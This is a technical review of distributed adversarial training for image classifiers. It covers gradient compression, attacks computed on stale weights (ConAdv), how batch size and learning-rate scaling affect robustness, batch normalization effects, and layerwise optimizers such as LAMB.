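Here $\|g\|_2$ is the length of the gradient, and $\xi_i$ is a multiple of $1/2^b$ for a $b$-bit format. The program rounds $|g_i|/\|g\|_2$ up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average. For example, a value three tenths of the way from one level to the next rounds up 30% of the time.

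| Gradient format | Communication for PGD, seconds per epoch | PGD: clean accuracy | PGD: robust accuracy | FGSM: clean accuracy | FGSM: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 898 | 63.75% | 38.45% | 58.02% | 40.27% |
| 16 bits | 850 | 61.77% | 38.40% | 54.71% | 39.29% |
| 8 bits | 592 | 56.53% | 37.90% | 50.11% | 36.38% |
| 8 bits, both directions | 1,091 | 53.09% | 34.59% | 48.27% | 33.20% |
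| 32 bits, fast network | 15 | 63.43% | 38.55% | 57.60% | 41.70% |

With PGD, 8-bit gradients lowered robust accuracy by only 0.55 points, the figure that Zhang and colleagues emphasise, but they also lowered clean accuracy by 7.2 points. They shortened an epoch by about 16%. With FGSM, robust accuracy fell by 3.9 points and clean accuracy by 7.9. The fast network saved far more time with almost no change in accuracy.

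Eight bits are probably too few because the levels are spaced relative to the length of the whole gradient. A ResNet-50 has 25.6 million weights, so a typical entry is about 1/5,000 of that length, while the smallest nonzero level is 1/256. If the program compresses the gradient as a single vector, rounding turns a typical entry into zero about 95% of the time and makes it roughly 20 times too large otherwise. The rounded values are correct on average, but each update is very noisy. With 16 bits, a typical entry is about 13 levels above zero, so rounding changes it little.

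Compressing gradients from 32 to 16 bits also saved less time than the halved size suggests, reducing communication time by only 5%. This may be because each machine scales its gradient by a different length, so the machines can't simply add compressed gradients as they pass them around the ring. If each machine instead sent its full 16-bit gradient to the five others, a 1-gigabit link would need about 850 seconds per epoch, which matches the measured time. The paper's data totals imply that the 32-bit gradients were also sent this way, but that would have taken about 1,700 seconds, nearly twice the measured time.

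Compressing gradients in both directions was slower than not compressing them. The two-way method used a parameter server, which compressed the averaged gradient again before returning it. All the data had to pass through the server's single link, first from five computers and then back to them. At 1 gigabit per second, this takes at least 850 seconds per epoch even with 8-bit gradients.

Training fewer weights also reduces communication. *Lorica* (2025) describes adversarial fine-tuning across many devices, each of which keeps most of a trained network fixed and adjusts only small added modules. Sending only these modules cut communication time by a factor of 50. The method starts from a good trained model, so it doesn't directly replace all-reduce in training from scratch.

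Machines can also exchange information with only a few neighbours instead of averaging over the whole group. In simulations in *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (2025), this decentralized approach could reach higher accuracy than centralized training. But the simulations ran on a single GPU, and the paper leaves communication cost and running time to future work.

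### Attacking slightly outdated weights

Even with unlimited hardware, FGSM training needs two passes in sequence, because the second can't start until the attack is finished. In *Concurrent Adversarial Learning for Large-Batch Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) removed this wait by making adversarial examples against the weights from one update earlier.

Let $\theta_t$ be the weights before update $t$. The method, ConAdv, works as follows:

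1. When update $t$ begins, the machines already hold adversarial examples for the current batch, which they made using $\theta_{t-1}$.
2. Some processors compute the weight gradient at $\theta_t$, using both the clean images and these adversarial examples.
3. At the same time, other processors attack the next batch using $\theta_t$.
4. The machines average the weight gradients and update the weights to $\theta_{t+1}$. The examples for the next batch are now one update out of date.

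For an image $x$ with label $y$ in the current batch, the attack and the update are

$$\hat{x} = x + \alpha\, \nabla_x L(\theta_{t-1}, x, y)$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{2}\, \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta_t, x, y) + L(\theta_t, \hat{x}, y)\big]$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the attack step and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The network has separate batch normalization layers for clean and adversarial images.

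#### Speed

ConAdv does the same amount of arithmetic as the sequential version, so it saves time only if there are enough processors to run both computations at once. Processors are left over when a batch can't be divided any further. Liu and colleagues wanted at least 64 images per worker for accurate batch normalization, which limits a batch of 32,000 to about 500 workers. Any additional processors can work on the next attack.

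The tests ran on TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. With a batch size of 2,000 and as many processors as the batch could use, ConAdv processed 71.3 images per millisecond, compared with 36.1 for sequential adversarial training and 75.7 for ordinary training. In the normal setting, with one core for every 64 images, ConAdv was about 1.5 times as fast as the sequential version. The table shows training times for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

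| Batch size | Ordinary training | Sequential adversarial training | ConAdv | Speedup from ConAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 1,194 s | 1,657 s | 1,277 s | 1.3 |
| 32,000 | 622 s | 1,191 s | 677 s | 1.8 |
| 64,000 | not reported | 592 s | 227 s | 2.6 |

The last speedup is suspiciously large. Running two equally long passes at the same time can at best halve the training time, and doubling the batch size shouldn't make ConAdv three times as fast, so some other difference between the runs probably contributed.

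The method would help less with PGD. One update of delay lets the $K$ attack passes overlap with one final pass, so an update takes the time of $K$ passes instead of $K+1$. This saves half the time with one attack step, a fifth with four and 3% with thirty. To hide all $K$ steps, groups of machines would have to attack several future batches at once, using weights that are further out of date.

#### The effect of staleness

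Liu and colleagues proved a limit on how far an outdated attack can be from a current one. If $x^*(\theta)$ is the worst-case input for weights $\theta$ and the delay is $\tau$ updates, then

$$\|x^*(\theta_t) - x^*(\theta_{t-\tau})\| \le \frac{L_{x\theta}}{\mu}\, \eta\, \tau\, M_g$$

$L_{x\theta}$ limits how quickly the input gradient changes with the weights, $M_g$ is the largest possible weight gradient, and $\mu$ describes how sharply the loss curves downwards around its maximum. The error grows with the delay and the learning rate, so they chose $\tau = 1$. Their convergence proof also leaves an error that depends on $\tau$ and doesn't vanish with longer training.

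The proof assumes that the loss has a single, well-rounded peak within the permitted range of perturbations. Real networks don't generally satisfy this, so the result is useful mainly for identifying which factors matter. It also suggests that large batches could make staleness worse, since they usually come with higher learning rates. At a batch size of 96,000, ImageNet training has about 13 updates per epoch, and each update covers as many images as 750 updates at a batch size of 128.

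*Asynchronous Sharpness-Aware Minimization For Fast and Accurate Deep Learning* (2025) applies the same idea to a method that perturbs the weights instead of the inputs. It computes the perturbation from an earlier gradient so that two passes can overlap. According to the paper, too long a delay can slow convergence.

#### Accuracy at a batch size of 96,000

Liu and colleagues wanted to improve clean accuracy rather than robustness. They used adversarial examples as data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of images so that the network generalises better. Their comparison included AutoAugment, which applies a learned set of ordinary image changes such as rotations and colour shifts. All the networks trained for 90 epochs, and the table gives their accuracies on unmodified images.

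| Training method | Batch 32,000 | Batch 64,000 | Batch 96,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.6% | 75.3% | 74.3% |
| AutoAugment | 76.9% | 75.6% | 74.3% |
| Sequential adversarial training | 77.3% | 76.2% | 75.3% |
| ConAdv | 77.3% | 76.2% | 75.3% |
| ConAdv and AutoAugment | 78.3% | 77.3% | 76.2% |

At a batch size of 96,000, only the combination of ConAdv and AutoAugment exceeded the 75.9% accuracy target of MLPerf, a standard speed benchmark for machine learning. ConAdv matched the clean accuracy of sequential adversarial training to the first decimal place at every batch size from 1,000 to 96,000, so the delay of one update did not visibly reduce clean accuracy.

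This is weak evidence about robustness, which Liu and colleagues did not measure. At a batch size of 32,000, clean accuracy stayed between 77.2% and 77.4% as they raised the attack's perturbation setting from 1 to 12, so staleness could have weakened the attack considerably without changing clean accuracy. Half of their training loss came from clean images, while Mądry and colleagues' method trains only on adversarial ones.

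Computing attacks with outdated weights might harm training or might be safe. *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* (2020) describes examples made against different weights as "decoupled or suboptimal". In Mądry and colleagues' tests, their robust model resisted FGSM examples from a separately trained network far better than examples made against its own weights. But weights one update apart are much more alike than two separately trained networks, so most input gradients should keep the same sign. Measuring the effect would take two robust training runs that differ only in whether the attack uses current or outdated weights, and an AutoAttack evaluation of both at several batch sizes.

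## Does a larger batch make a model less robust?

A larger batch often makes a model less robust if the learning rate stays the same, but most of this drop in robustness disappears when the learning rate rises with the batch size. The effect of batch size can be very large in ordinarily trained models, which never see adversarial examples during training. In the best-controlled tests of adversarially trained models, robustness differed by only one or two percentage points, and the larger batch sometimes produced the more robust model.

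### Flat minima and ordinary training

The usual argument against large batches concerns the shape of the loss as a function of the weights. Training ends near a minimum $\theta^*$, where the gradient is close to zero. If the weights then move by a small amount $v$, the loss becomes approximately

$$L(\theta^*+v) \approx L(\theta^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, v^\top H v$$

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_1$, is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. A minimum is called flat if $\lambda_1$ is small and sharp if it is large.

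Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that networks in flat minima work better on new data. The loss on new data differs slightly from the training loss, so its minimum lies in a slightly different place. This shift raises the loss much more when the minimum is sharp than when it is flat. In 2016, Keskar and colleagues reported that large batches tend to end in sharp minima. One explanation is that small batches give noisy gradients, which can knock the weights out of a sharp minimum, while a large batch averages most of this noise away.

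The argument extends to robustness because changing the input can have the same effect as changing the weights. If the first layer multiplies an input $x$ by a matrix $W$, then

$$W(x+\delta) = \left(W + \frac{W\delta x^\top}{\|x\|^2}\right)x$$

A network that tolerates changes to its weights might therefore also tolerate changes to its inputs. But the link is weak, because each image needs a different change to the weights, while $\lambda_1$ describes how one shared change affects the average loss.

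In *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on networks trained without adversarial examples. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with batch sizes from 16 to 2,048 and otherwise identical settings. Every run continued until the training loss was 0.001 or lower, so the large-batch models were not undertrained. The table shows the curvature of the training loss and the accuracy on test images, with and without an FGSM attack.

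| Batch size | Curvature $\lambda_1$ | Clean accuracy | FGSM, radius 0.01 | FGSM, radius 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.64 | 77.68% | 42.70% | 30.38% |
| 64 | 0.77 | 77.32% | 44.76% | 32.59% |
| 128 | 1.33 | 78.84% | 39.09% | 25.2% |
| 256 | 3.34 | 78.54% | 34.94% | 19.99% |
| 512 | 16.88 | 79.25% | 25.08% | 12.94% |
| 1,024 | 51.67 | 78.50% | 21.57% | 8.40% |
| 2,048 | 80.18 | 77.31% | 16.31% | 3.77% |

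Clean accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy at the larger radius fell from 30% to under 4%, and curvature rose 125-fold. The decline began only above a batch size of 64. A second CIFAR-10 network followed the same pattern, and its accuracy at the larger radius fell from 38% at batch size 256 to 16% at 2,048.

The result for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, is less reliable. Accuracy at the larger radius fell from 34.48% at batch size 64 to 28.37% at 512. But the published figures for clean accuracy, curvature and attacked test accuracy are identical at batch sizes 256 and 512, which suggests a copying error.

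FGSM is also a weak test. Yao and colleagues saw no difference when they repeated the batch-size comparison with a ten-step attack, but on another CIFAR-10 network in the same paper, accuracy was 15.25% under FGSM and 4.46% under the ten-step attack.

### The ratio of learning rate to batch size

Yao and colleagues changed the batch size without changing the learning rate to match. Large-batch training usually follows the linear scaling rule, which Goyal and colleagues introduced in 2017 for ordinary ImageNet training. The rule multiplies the learning rate $\eta$ by $k$ when the batch size grows by a factor of $k$.

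To see why, compare $k$ updates on small batches with one update on all their examples together. If $g_j(\theta)$ is the average gradient on small batch $j$, the two procedures change the weights by

$$-\eta \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} g_j(\theta_{t+j}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad -k\eta \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} g_j(\theta_t)$$

The factors of $k$ cancel in the second expression, so the results match if the gradients change little over the $k$ small updates. The rule fails when the gradients change quickly, as they do early in training, or when $k\eta$ is so large that training becomes unstable. Adversarial training adds another difference, because the attacks on a large batch all use the same weights $\theta_t$, while the attacks on later small batches use weights that have already been updated.

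The rule also preserves the effect of gradient noise. Averaging over $B$ examples divides the variance of the noise by $B$, so an update moves the weights by a distance proportional to $\eta$ and adds noise with a variance proportional to $\eta^2/B$. The noise variance per unit of movement is therefore proportional to $\eta/B$, which the rule keeps constant. At a fixed learning rate, this ratio is 128 times smaller with a batch of 2,048 than with a batch of 16. If noise keeps training out of sharp minima, the ratio should matter more than the batch size.

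Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam (2019), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Small vs Large Batch Training*, tested this on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. They trained four networks, including the one in the table above, for 100 epochs with three settings:

- a fixed learning rate of 0.01;
- a constant ratio $\eta/B$ of 0.00015625, which gives a learning rate of 0.01 at batch size 64 and 0.32 at 2,048;
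- Yao and colleagues' recipe, which starts at 0.01, uses momentum and halves the rate every five epochs.

Using Yao and colleagues' recipe, Kamath and colleagues also found that larger batches brought higher curvature and lower accuracy under attack. When they kept the ratio constant, clean accuracy, curvature, and accuracy under FGSM and PGD varied little with batch size for every network and dataset. The drop that Yao and colleagues measured is real, but it seems to come from the falling ratio rather than from the large batches themselves.

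Momentum adds a fraction $m$ of the previous update to the current one, which multiplies the effective step size by about $1/(1-m)$. With a fixed learning rate, higher momentum usually lowered the curvature and made the models more robust, which is consistent with larger steps helping. With a constant ratio, momentum made little consistent difference.

These experiments used small datasets and mostly small networks. Kamath and colleagues did not test adversarial training, which they described as a further step.

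### Is curvature the cause?

Sharp minima and weak robustness often occur together, but the evidence that one causes the other is poor. Kamath and colleagues found a direct counterexample when they trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST with a fixed learning rate. Larger batches raised the curvature but also raised accuracy under FGSM and PGD attacks.

Yao and colleagues had warned that curvature in the weights has no general link to robustness to input changes. For a model with one weight and the loss $(\theta x - y)^2$, the curvature is $2x^2$ with respect to the weight and $2\theta^2$ with respect to the input, so either can be large while the other is small. They also measured the gradient and curvature with respect to the input, and neither predicted robustness. On test images, the batch-512 model had less than half the average input gradient and input curvature of the batch-32 model,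 but it was less accurate at the larger radius (12.94% versus 31.23%). Yao and colleagues suggest that the large-batch model's decision boundaries were less stable. Alternatively, misclassified images, which often have large gradients, may have dominated the averages.

Curvature also depends on the scale of the weights. If batch normalization follows a layer, doubling that layer's weights leaves the network's output unchanged but divides the curvature with respect to those weights by four. Yao and colleagues argued that such objections do not apply when only training settings differ. But training settings can change the size of the weights, and their main network used batch normalization but no weight decay (a term that shrinks the weights at each update). Some of the 125-fold rise in curvature may therefore reflect smaller weights rather than a more sensitive network.

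Recent theory supports only a limited version of the flat-minimum argument. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026) conclude in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* that flatness implies robustness close to an input but not further away. In a summary of the work, they report that adversarial examples in their experiments often lay in large, flat regions where the model was confidently wrong.

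Opazo (2026) argues in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* that even the local guarantee has a gap. At a minimum of the training loss, the average gradient over the training set is zero, but the gradients for single examples usually are not. Opazo's counterexample uses three training examples with the same input, $x = 1$, two from one class and one from the other. The best model gives the larger class a probability of 2/3, and the three gradients cancel. Moving the input to 0.99 raises the loss for the larger class by 0.00232, over 210 times the limit of 0.000011 from Walter and colleagues' formula.

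Omitting the first-order term matters in trained networks too. For a small perturbation of size $\rho$, this term is larger than the curvature term because it grows with $\rho$ rather than $\rho^2$. Opazo perturbed the last-layer features of five CIFAR-10 networks, using a safe radius based on curvature alone. The loss rose by more than the permitted amount for 24% of model–image pairs.

*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, a 2025 paper, reports that regularised models often reach sharper minima than unregularised ones, yet are more robust. The paper measures robustness by averaging over perturbations rather than finding the worst one, so the result does not directly concern adversarial attacks.

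The best settings may also depend on the attacker. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) studied attackers who cannot see the model's weights. Lowering the learning rate improved robustness by up to 64% against transfer attacks, in which the attacker prepares adversarial examples on a different model. Raising it improved robustness by up to 28% against query attacks, in which the attacker repeatedly tests inputs on the target. Zimmer and Karame attribute this to smoothness, because smoother models are harder to fool by searching but more vulnerable to adversarial examples prepared on other models. If they are right, a larger batch at a fixed learning rate should help against transfer attacks and hurt against query attacks.

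### Batch size in adversarial training

Results from ordinary training may not apply to adversarial training, which also affects curvature. When Yao and colleagues trained networks for a few more epochs on adversarial examples, with the batch size fixed, the curvature fell. They concluded that robust training and large batches have opposite effects on curvature. This does not establish which effect is stronger when a lab uses both.

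Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, varied the batch size in PGD training on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. They trained a ResNet-18 and the larger WRN-34-10, a network with 34 layers that are ten times wider than usual. Training lasted 110 epochs, and the learning rate fell by a factor of ten at epochs 100 and 105. For each run, they kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy under ten-step PGD. The table shows that accuracy, first with a starting learning rate of 0.1 for every batch size, then with a starting rate that scales linearly with batch size and equals 0.1 at 128.

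| Batch size | ResNet-18, fixed rate | ResNet-18, scaled rate | WRN-34-10, fixed rate | WRN-34-10, scaled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 51.31% | 52.48% | 54.69% | 54.86% |
| 128 | 53.58% | 53.58% | 56.60% | 56.60% |
| 256 | 52.20% | 52.52% | 52.90% | 56.09% |
| 512 | 50.69% | 53.36% | 50.17% | 55.49% |

When the batch size rose from 128 to 512 at a fixed learning rate, the larger network lost 6.4 points and the smaller one 2.9. Scaling the learning rate linearly with batch size reduced these losses to 1.1 and 0.2 points. A batch size of 64 was also worse than 128 for both networks, with or without scaling, so the results do not show a steady decline as batch size increases. Pang and colleagues had taken their settings from earlier work that used a batch size of 128, which may have favoured that size.

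The fixed-rate runs at larger batch sizes also received less weight decay. Each update shrinks the weights in proportion to the learning rate, and an epoch at batch size 512 has a quarter as many updates as one at 128, so the weights shrink a quarter as much. Scaling the learning rate linearly with batch size restores the total shrinkage. Pang and colleagues found that a small change in the weight decay setting could lower robust accuracy by more than 7 points, and that networks with less weight decay learned faster but overfitted more. The weaker decay could help explain why larger batches at a fixed rate lowered robust accuracy while raising clean accuracy, from 82.52% to 83.40% for ResNet-18.

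In the same year, Gowal and colleagues ran a similar test with a WRN-28-10 and a stronger set of attacks. They trained some models on CIFAR-10 alone and others with 500,000 extra images.

| Batch size | Learning rate | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 only | Robust accuracy, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.1 | 50.80% ± 0.23 | 56.71% |
| 256 | 0.1 | 50.74% | 57.57% |
| 512 | 0.2 | 51.68% | 57.75% |
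| 1,024 | 0.4 | 50.60% | 58.41% ± 0.25 |

Without extra data, robust accuracy was highest at a batch size of 512, and almost as high at 1,024 as at 128. With extra data, it rose with each increase in batch size, by 1.7 points in total. Clean accuracy without extra data was slightly higher at 128 (84.85%) than at larger sizes (about 83.4%), but it varied by 1.2 points between runs at 128.

Pang et al. and Gowal et al. disagree about whether a batch size of 512 is better than 128 when the learning rate rises with the batch. The differences are about one point in either direction, small enough that other details of the training could explain them.

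### Updates, tuning and chance

Pang and colleagues trained every model for 110 epochs, which gave about 43,000 updates at batch size 128 but only 10,800 at 512. A drop in robustness at the larger batch size could therefore come from too few updates, which a lab could fix by training for longer.

Gowal and colleagues' results suggest that the number of updates alone does not determine robustness. If all their CIFAR-10 runs lasted the default 200 epochs, the batch-1,024 run made about 9,800 updates and reached 50.60%. A separate 50-epoch run at batch size 128 made twice as many updates but reached only 47.25%. The large-batch run compensated for its fewer updates with a higher learning rate and four times as many passes over the data.

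Training for too long can also reduce robust accuracy, because of robust overfitting. With extra data and a batch size of 1,024, robust accuracy was 57.37% after 200 epochs, 58.41% after 400 and 56.98% after 800. Gowal and colleagues scaled the learning rate only above a batch size of 256, so the ratio $\eta/B$ was twice as high at 128 as at the larger sizes. If the batch-128 run also lasted 400 epochs, its learning rate summed over all steps was the same as in the 800-epoch run at 1,024. The two runs had similar robust accuracy, 56.71% and 56.98%. Some of the apparent benefit of larger batches may therefore come from overtraining at batch size 128. Between 256 and 1,024, where the ratio was constant, robust accuracy rose by only 0.84 points.

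Linear scaling is a reasonable starting point for choosing the learning rate, but it does not guarantee the best rate for each batch size. Neither paper reports a full search over learning rates and weight decay at every batch size. One could favour either small or large batches, since the starting settings came from earlier experiments with a batch size of 128.

Chance also affects these results. Gowal and colleagues trained their default model ten times and used the variation between runs to calculate the ± figures. For each of the other settings, they trained two models and kept the one that did better on held-out images, which slightly favours those settings. The gain of 0.88 points at batch size 512 is nearly four times the spread between default runs, so it is probably not just noise, but a gap of 0.2 points is too small to distinguish from noise. Pang and colleagues give a single figure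 for each setting, with no measure of the variation between runs.

Pang and colleagues also reported results for different batch sizes only under ten-step PGD. A one-point difference between batch sizes could grow or disappear under AutoAttack, which is stronger. In another of their experiments, which used weaker attacks early in training, accuracy fell by 0.93 points under PGD and 1.91 under AutoAttack.

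A large batch may also weaken the training attacks, since Redgrave and Crum found that averaging the loss over more images made attacks less successful.

### Batch normalization

Batch size also changes what many networks compute. During training, a batch normalization layer rescales each activation $a$ using the mean $\mu_B$ and variance $\sigma_B^2$ over the current batch:

$$\hat{a} = \frac{a - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_B^2 + c}}$$

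where $c$ is a small constant. The estimates become more precise with more images. They also change during a PGD attack, because every attack step alters the images. As Gowal and colleagues point out, batch size therefore affects the adversarial examples as well as the weight update.

When training is spread over several machines, batch normalization usually depends on the number of images per device rather than the total batch size. Gowal and colleagues divided their batches over 32 processor cores, so each core received four images from a batch of 128 and 32 images from a batch of 1,024. Unless the cores shared their statistics, normalization was much noisier for the small-batch models. A lab that adds GPUs but keeps 32 images per GPU enlarges the batch without changing the normalization.

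Xie and Yuille (2019) showed in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* how much normalization can matter on ImageNet. They trained a ResNet-152 with the same targeted attack, radius of 16 and batch size of 4,096 as Xie and colleagues' 128-GPU runs, and tested it with the same 2,000-step attack.

| Training images | Normalization | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and adversarial | Shared batch normalization | 20.9% |
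| Clean and adversarial | Separate batch normalization for each kind | 38.3% |
| Clean and adversarial | Group normalization | 39.0% |
| Adversarial only | Batch normalization | 39.2% |
| Adversarial only | Batch normalization, with running averages in the last 10 epochs | 42.2% |

Mixing clean and adversarial images almost halved robust accuracy when both shared the same normalization statistics. Xie and Yuille attribute this to the two kinds of image coming from different distributions, so that a single mean and variance fits neither well. Adversarial images did produce larger means and variances inside the network. Group normalization, which computes statistics for each image separately, avoided the problem, as did using separate normalization layers for clean and adversarial images. Mixing did not cause the same failure at a perturbation radius of 8, and other researchers have trained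 robust models on mixed images from smaller datasets.

The last row concerns a mismatch between the batch statistics used in training and the running averages used in testing. In ordinary training, the two usually agree by the end. In Xie and Yuille's adversarial training, the means agreed but some of the variances did not. Training with the running averages for the last ten epochs raised robust accuracy by 3 points without extra computation.

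At a batch size of 128 on CIFAR-10, the choice of statistics matters less. Pang and colleagues compared batch statistics with running averages during the training attacks in six networks. Running averages raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points, while AutoAttack accuracy rose or fell by at most 0.34 points.

Newer work also links normalization to robustness. *Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization* (2025) replaces the batch mean and variance with estimates designed to have less error, and reports better accuracy under FGSM and PGD attacks at several batch sizes. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) compares networks with and without batch normalization on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. It tests them with random noise, which is a much easier test than an attack. The networks with batch normalization often stayed accurate under weak noise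 but failed more abruptly as the noise grew.

### Results on ImageNet and in later work

Xie and Yuille also trained their best version, with running averages in the last ten epochs, at five batch sizes.

| Batch size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 62.6% | 42.0% |
| 1,024 | 63.1% | 43.1% |
| 2,048 | 62.7% | 43.3% |
| 4,096 | 62.1% | 42.2% |
| 8,192 | 61.8% | 41.9% |

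Across a 16-fold range of batch sizes, robust accuracy varied by at most 1.4 points and was highest at intermediate sizes. ImageNet has about 26 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, so even the batch-8,192 run made about 17,000 updates in 110 epochs, more than Pang and colleagues' batch-512 runs. In describing the comparison, Xie and Yuille don't give the learning rate for each batch size or the variation between runs, so the exact optimum is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues, however, lost accuracy on ImageNet at a batch size of 3,072.

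Later studies also point to different batch sizes for different amounts of data. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) examined datasets in which some classes have far fewer images than others. Batch sizes of 64 and 128 gave similar results, and both did better than larger ones. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes much larger training sets, of up to 300 million images. In preliminary runs, its authors chose the settings with the highest accuracy under a PGD attack:

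| Training images | Batch size | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 million | 1,024 | 0.3 |
| More than 10 million, up to 200 million | 2,048 | 0.2 |
| 300 million | 2,048 | 0.1 |

The learning rate fell as the batch grew, whereas the linear scaling rule would raise it. These choices don't contradict the rule, because it applies to different batch sizes on the same training set, and here the amount of data changed too. They do show that a learning rate tuned on a small dataset may be too high for a much larger one.

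There seem to be no comparable tests from 2025 or 2026. Zimmer and Karame varied batch size only in ordinary training, and the recent work on flatness does not compare batch sizes in adversarial training.

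## What restores robustness when batches reach the thousands?

In the main ImageNet experiment on this question, a layerwise adaptive learning rate recovered about three quarters of the robustness lost with a large batch. It sets each layer's step size in proportion to the size of its weights. The experiment doesn't show that layerwise rates were necessary, because the large-batch baseline may have used a poorly chosen learning rate. Carefully tuning an ordinary optimizer, or training somewhat longer, might work as well.

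### A sixfold larger batch on ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues' 30-epoch ResNet-50 runs, timed above, used a radius of 2/255 and batch sizes of 512 and 3,072. The table gives averages over three runs, and its PGD column refers to a ten-step test attack.

| Training attack | Batch size | Layerwise rates | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
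| PGD | 512 | No | 62.70% | 40.38% | 37.46% |
| PGD | 3,072 | No | 57.09% | 34.02% | 30.98% |
| PGD | 3,072 | Yes | 63.75% | 38.45% | 36.04% |
| FGSM | 512 | No | 58.99% | 40.78% | 37.18% |
| FGSM | 3,072 | No | 55.04% | 35.03% | 32.16% |
| FGSM | 3,072 | Yes | 58.02% | 40.27% | 36.02% |

Without layerwise rates, the larger batch cost PGD training 6.4 points of robust accuracy and 5.6 points of clean accuracy. The likely cause is the smaller number of updates, since 30 epochs over ImageNet's training images give

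$$30 \cdot \frac{1{,}281{,}167}{512} \approx 75{,}000 \qquad\text{or}\qquad 30 \cdot \frac{1{,}281{,}167}{3{,}072} \approx 12{,}500$$

updates. With a sixth as many updates, training stops too early unless each one moves the weights further.

With layerwise learning rates, clean accuracy under PGD training ended one point above the small-batch result, but robust accuracy recovered less fully. FGSM training appeared to recover almost completely under the PGD test, with a gap of 0.5 points, but the gap was 1.2 points under AutoAttack, close to the 1.4 points for PGD training. Robust accuracy varied between runs by about 1.5 points for FGSM training and 0.5 for PGD training, so the FGSM gap could be due to chance.

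### One learning rate for each layer

Ordinary gradient descent uses the same learning rate for every layer, although layers differ greatly in how large a step they tolerate. *Large Batch Training of Convolutional Networks* (You, Gitman and Ginsburg, 2017) measured this in a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, by dividing the Euclidean length of each layer's weights by the length of its gradient after one training step. The ratio was 5.76 for the first convolutional layer and 1,345 for one of the last layers. A learning rate of 5.76 would move the first layer by the full length of its weights, which would wreck it, while changing the other layer by only 0.4%.

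Their solution, layer-wise adaptive rate scaling (LARS), gives each layer its own rate. *Navigating LLM Valley*, a 2026 survey of optimizers, still associates LARS mainly with large-batch training of image networks. Zhang and colleagues used a successor called LAMB, which You, Li and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Large Batch Optimization for Deep Learning*. For layer $i$ at update $t$, the rule is

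$$\theta_{t+1,i} = \theta_{t,i} - \eta_t\, \tau(\|\theta_{t,i}\|)\, \frac{u_{t,i}}{\|u_{t,i}\|}, \qquad \tau(z) = \min\{\max\{z, c_l\}, c_u\}$$

Each update has four steps:

1. The machines average their weight gradients, and the optimizer turns the average into a proposed direction $u_t$.
2. The program divides each layer's part of $u_t$ by its length, so that every layer's direction has length 1.
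3. It measures the length of each layer's weights and clips it to lie between $c_l$ and $c_u$. Zhang and colleagues set these limits to 0 and 10.
4. It multiplies the direction by this clipped length and by the global learning rate $\eta_t$.

The size of the gradient no longer affects the size of the step. The upper limit keeps layers with very large weights from taking very large steps. Here is an example with two layers and a learning rate of 0.01:

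| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the weights | 2 | 20 |
| Length of the proposed direction | 4 | 0.5 |
| Step with a shared rate | 0.04 (2% of the weights) | 0.005 (0.025%) |
| Clipped length $\tau$ | 2 | 10 |
| Step with layerwise rates | 0.02 (1%) | 0.1 (0.5%) |

An engineer would have to raise a shared rate twentyfold to change layer 2 by 0.5%, and that would change layer 1 by 40% in a single update. With layerwise rates, the two relative changes differ only by a factor of two, and they would be equal without clipping.

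LAMB takes its direction from Adam, a widely used optimizer that keeps running averages of each weight's gradient $g_t$ and squared gradient:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2, \qquad u_t = \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \zeta}$$

The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero, and the small constant $\zeta$ prevents division by zero. Zhang and colleagues set $\beta_1$ to 0.9 and $\beta_2$ to 0.999. LAMB adjusts the step first for each weight and then for each layer, while LARS uses the gradient with momentum and adjusts the step only for each layer.

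The rule needs some exceptions in practice. If $c_l = 0$, a group of weights that starts at exactly zero has length zero and never moves. Biases often start at zero, and *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (Nado, Shallue and colleagues, 2021) describes a widely used LARS program that leaves biases and batch normalization parameters out of the layerwise rule. The rule also gives a full step to a layer with a tiny gradient, which may be mostly noise. *Improving Layer-wise Adaptive Rate Methods using Trust Ratio Clipping* (Fong, Chen and Chen, 2020) found that the ratio $\tau/\|u\|$ in LAMB could become extreme and unstable, and that clipping the ratio itself improved results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

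### Warm-up

Warm-up starts training at a low learning rate and raises it over the first few epochs. You, Gitman and Ginsburg explain that a low rate is safe for every layer at the start, and the weights later grow enough to tolerate larger steps. In *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (2017), Goyal and colleagues combined warm-up with the linear scaling rule and preserved accuracy in ordinary ImageNet training up to a batch size of about 8,000, without layerwise rates.

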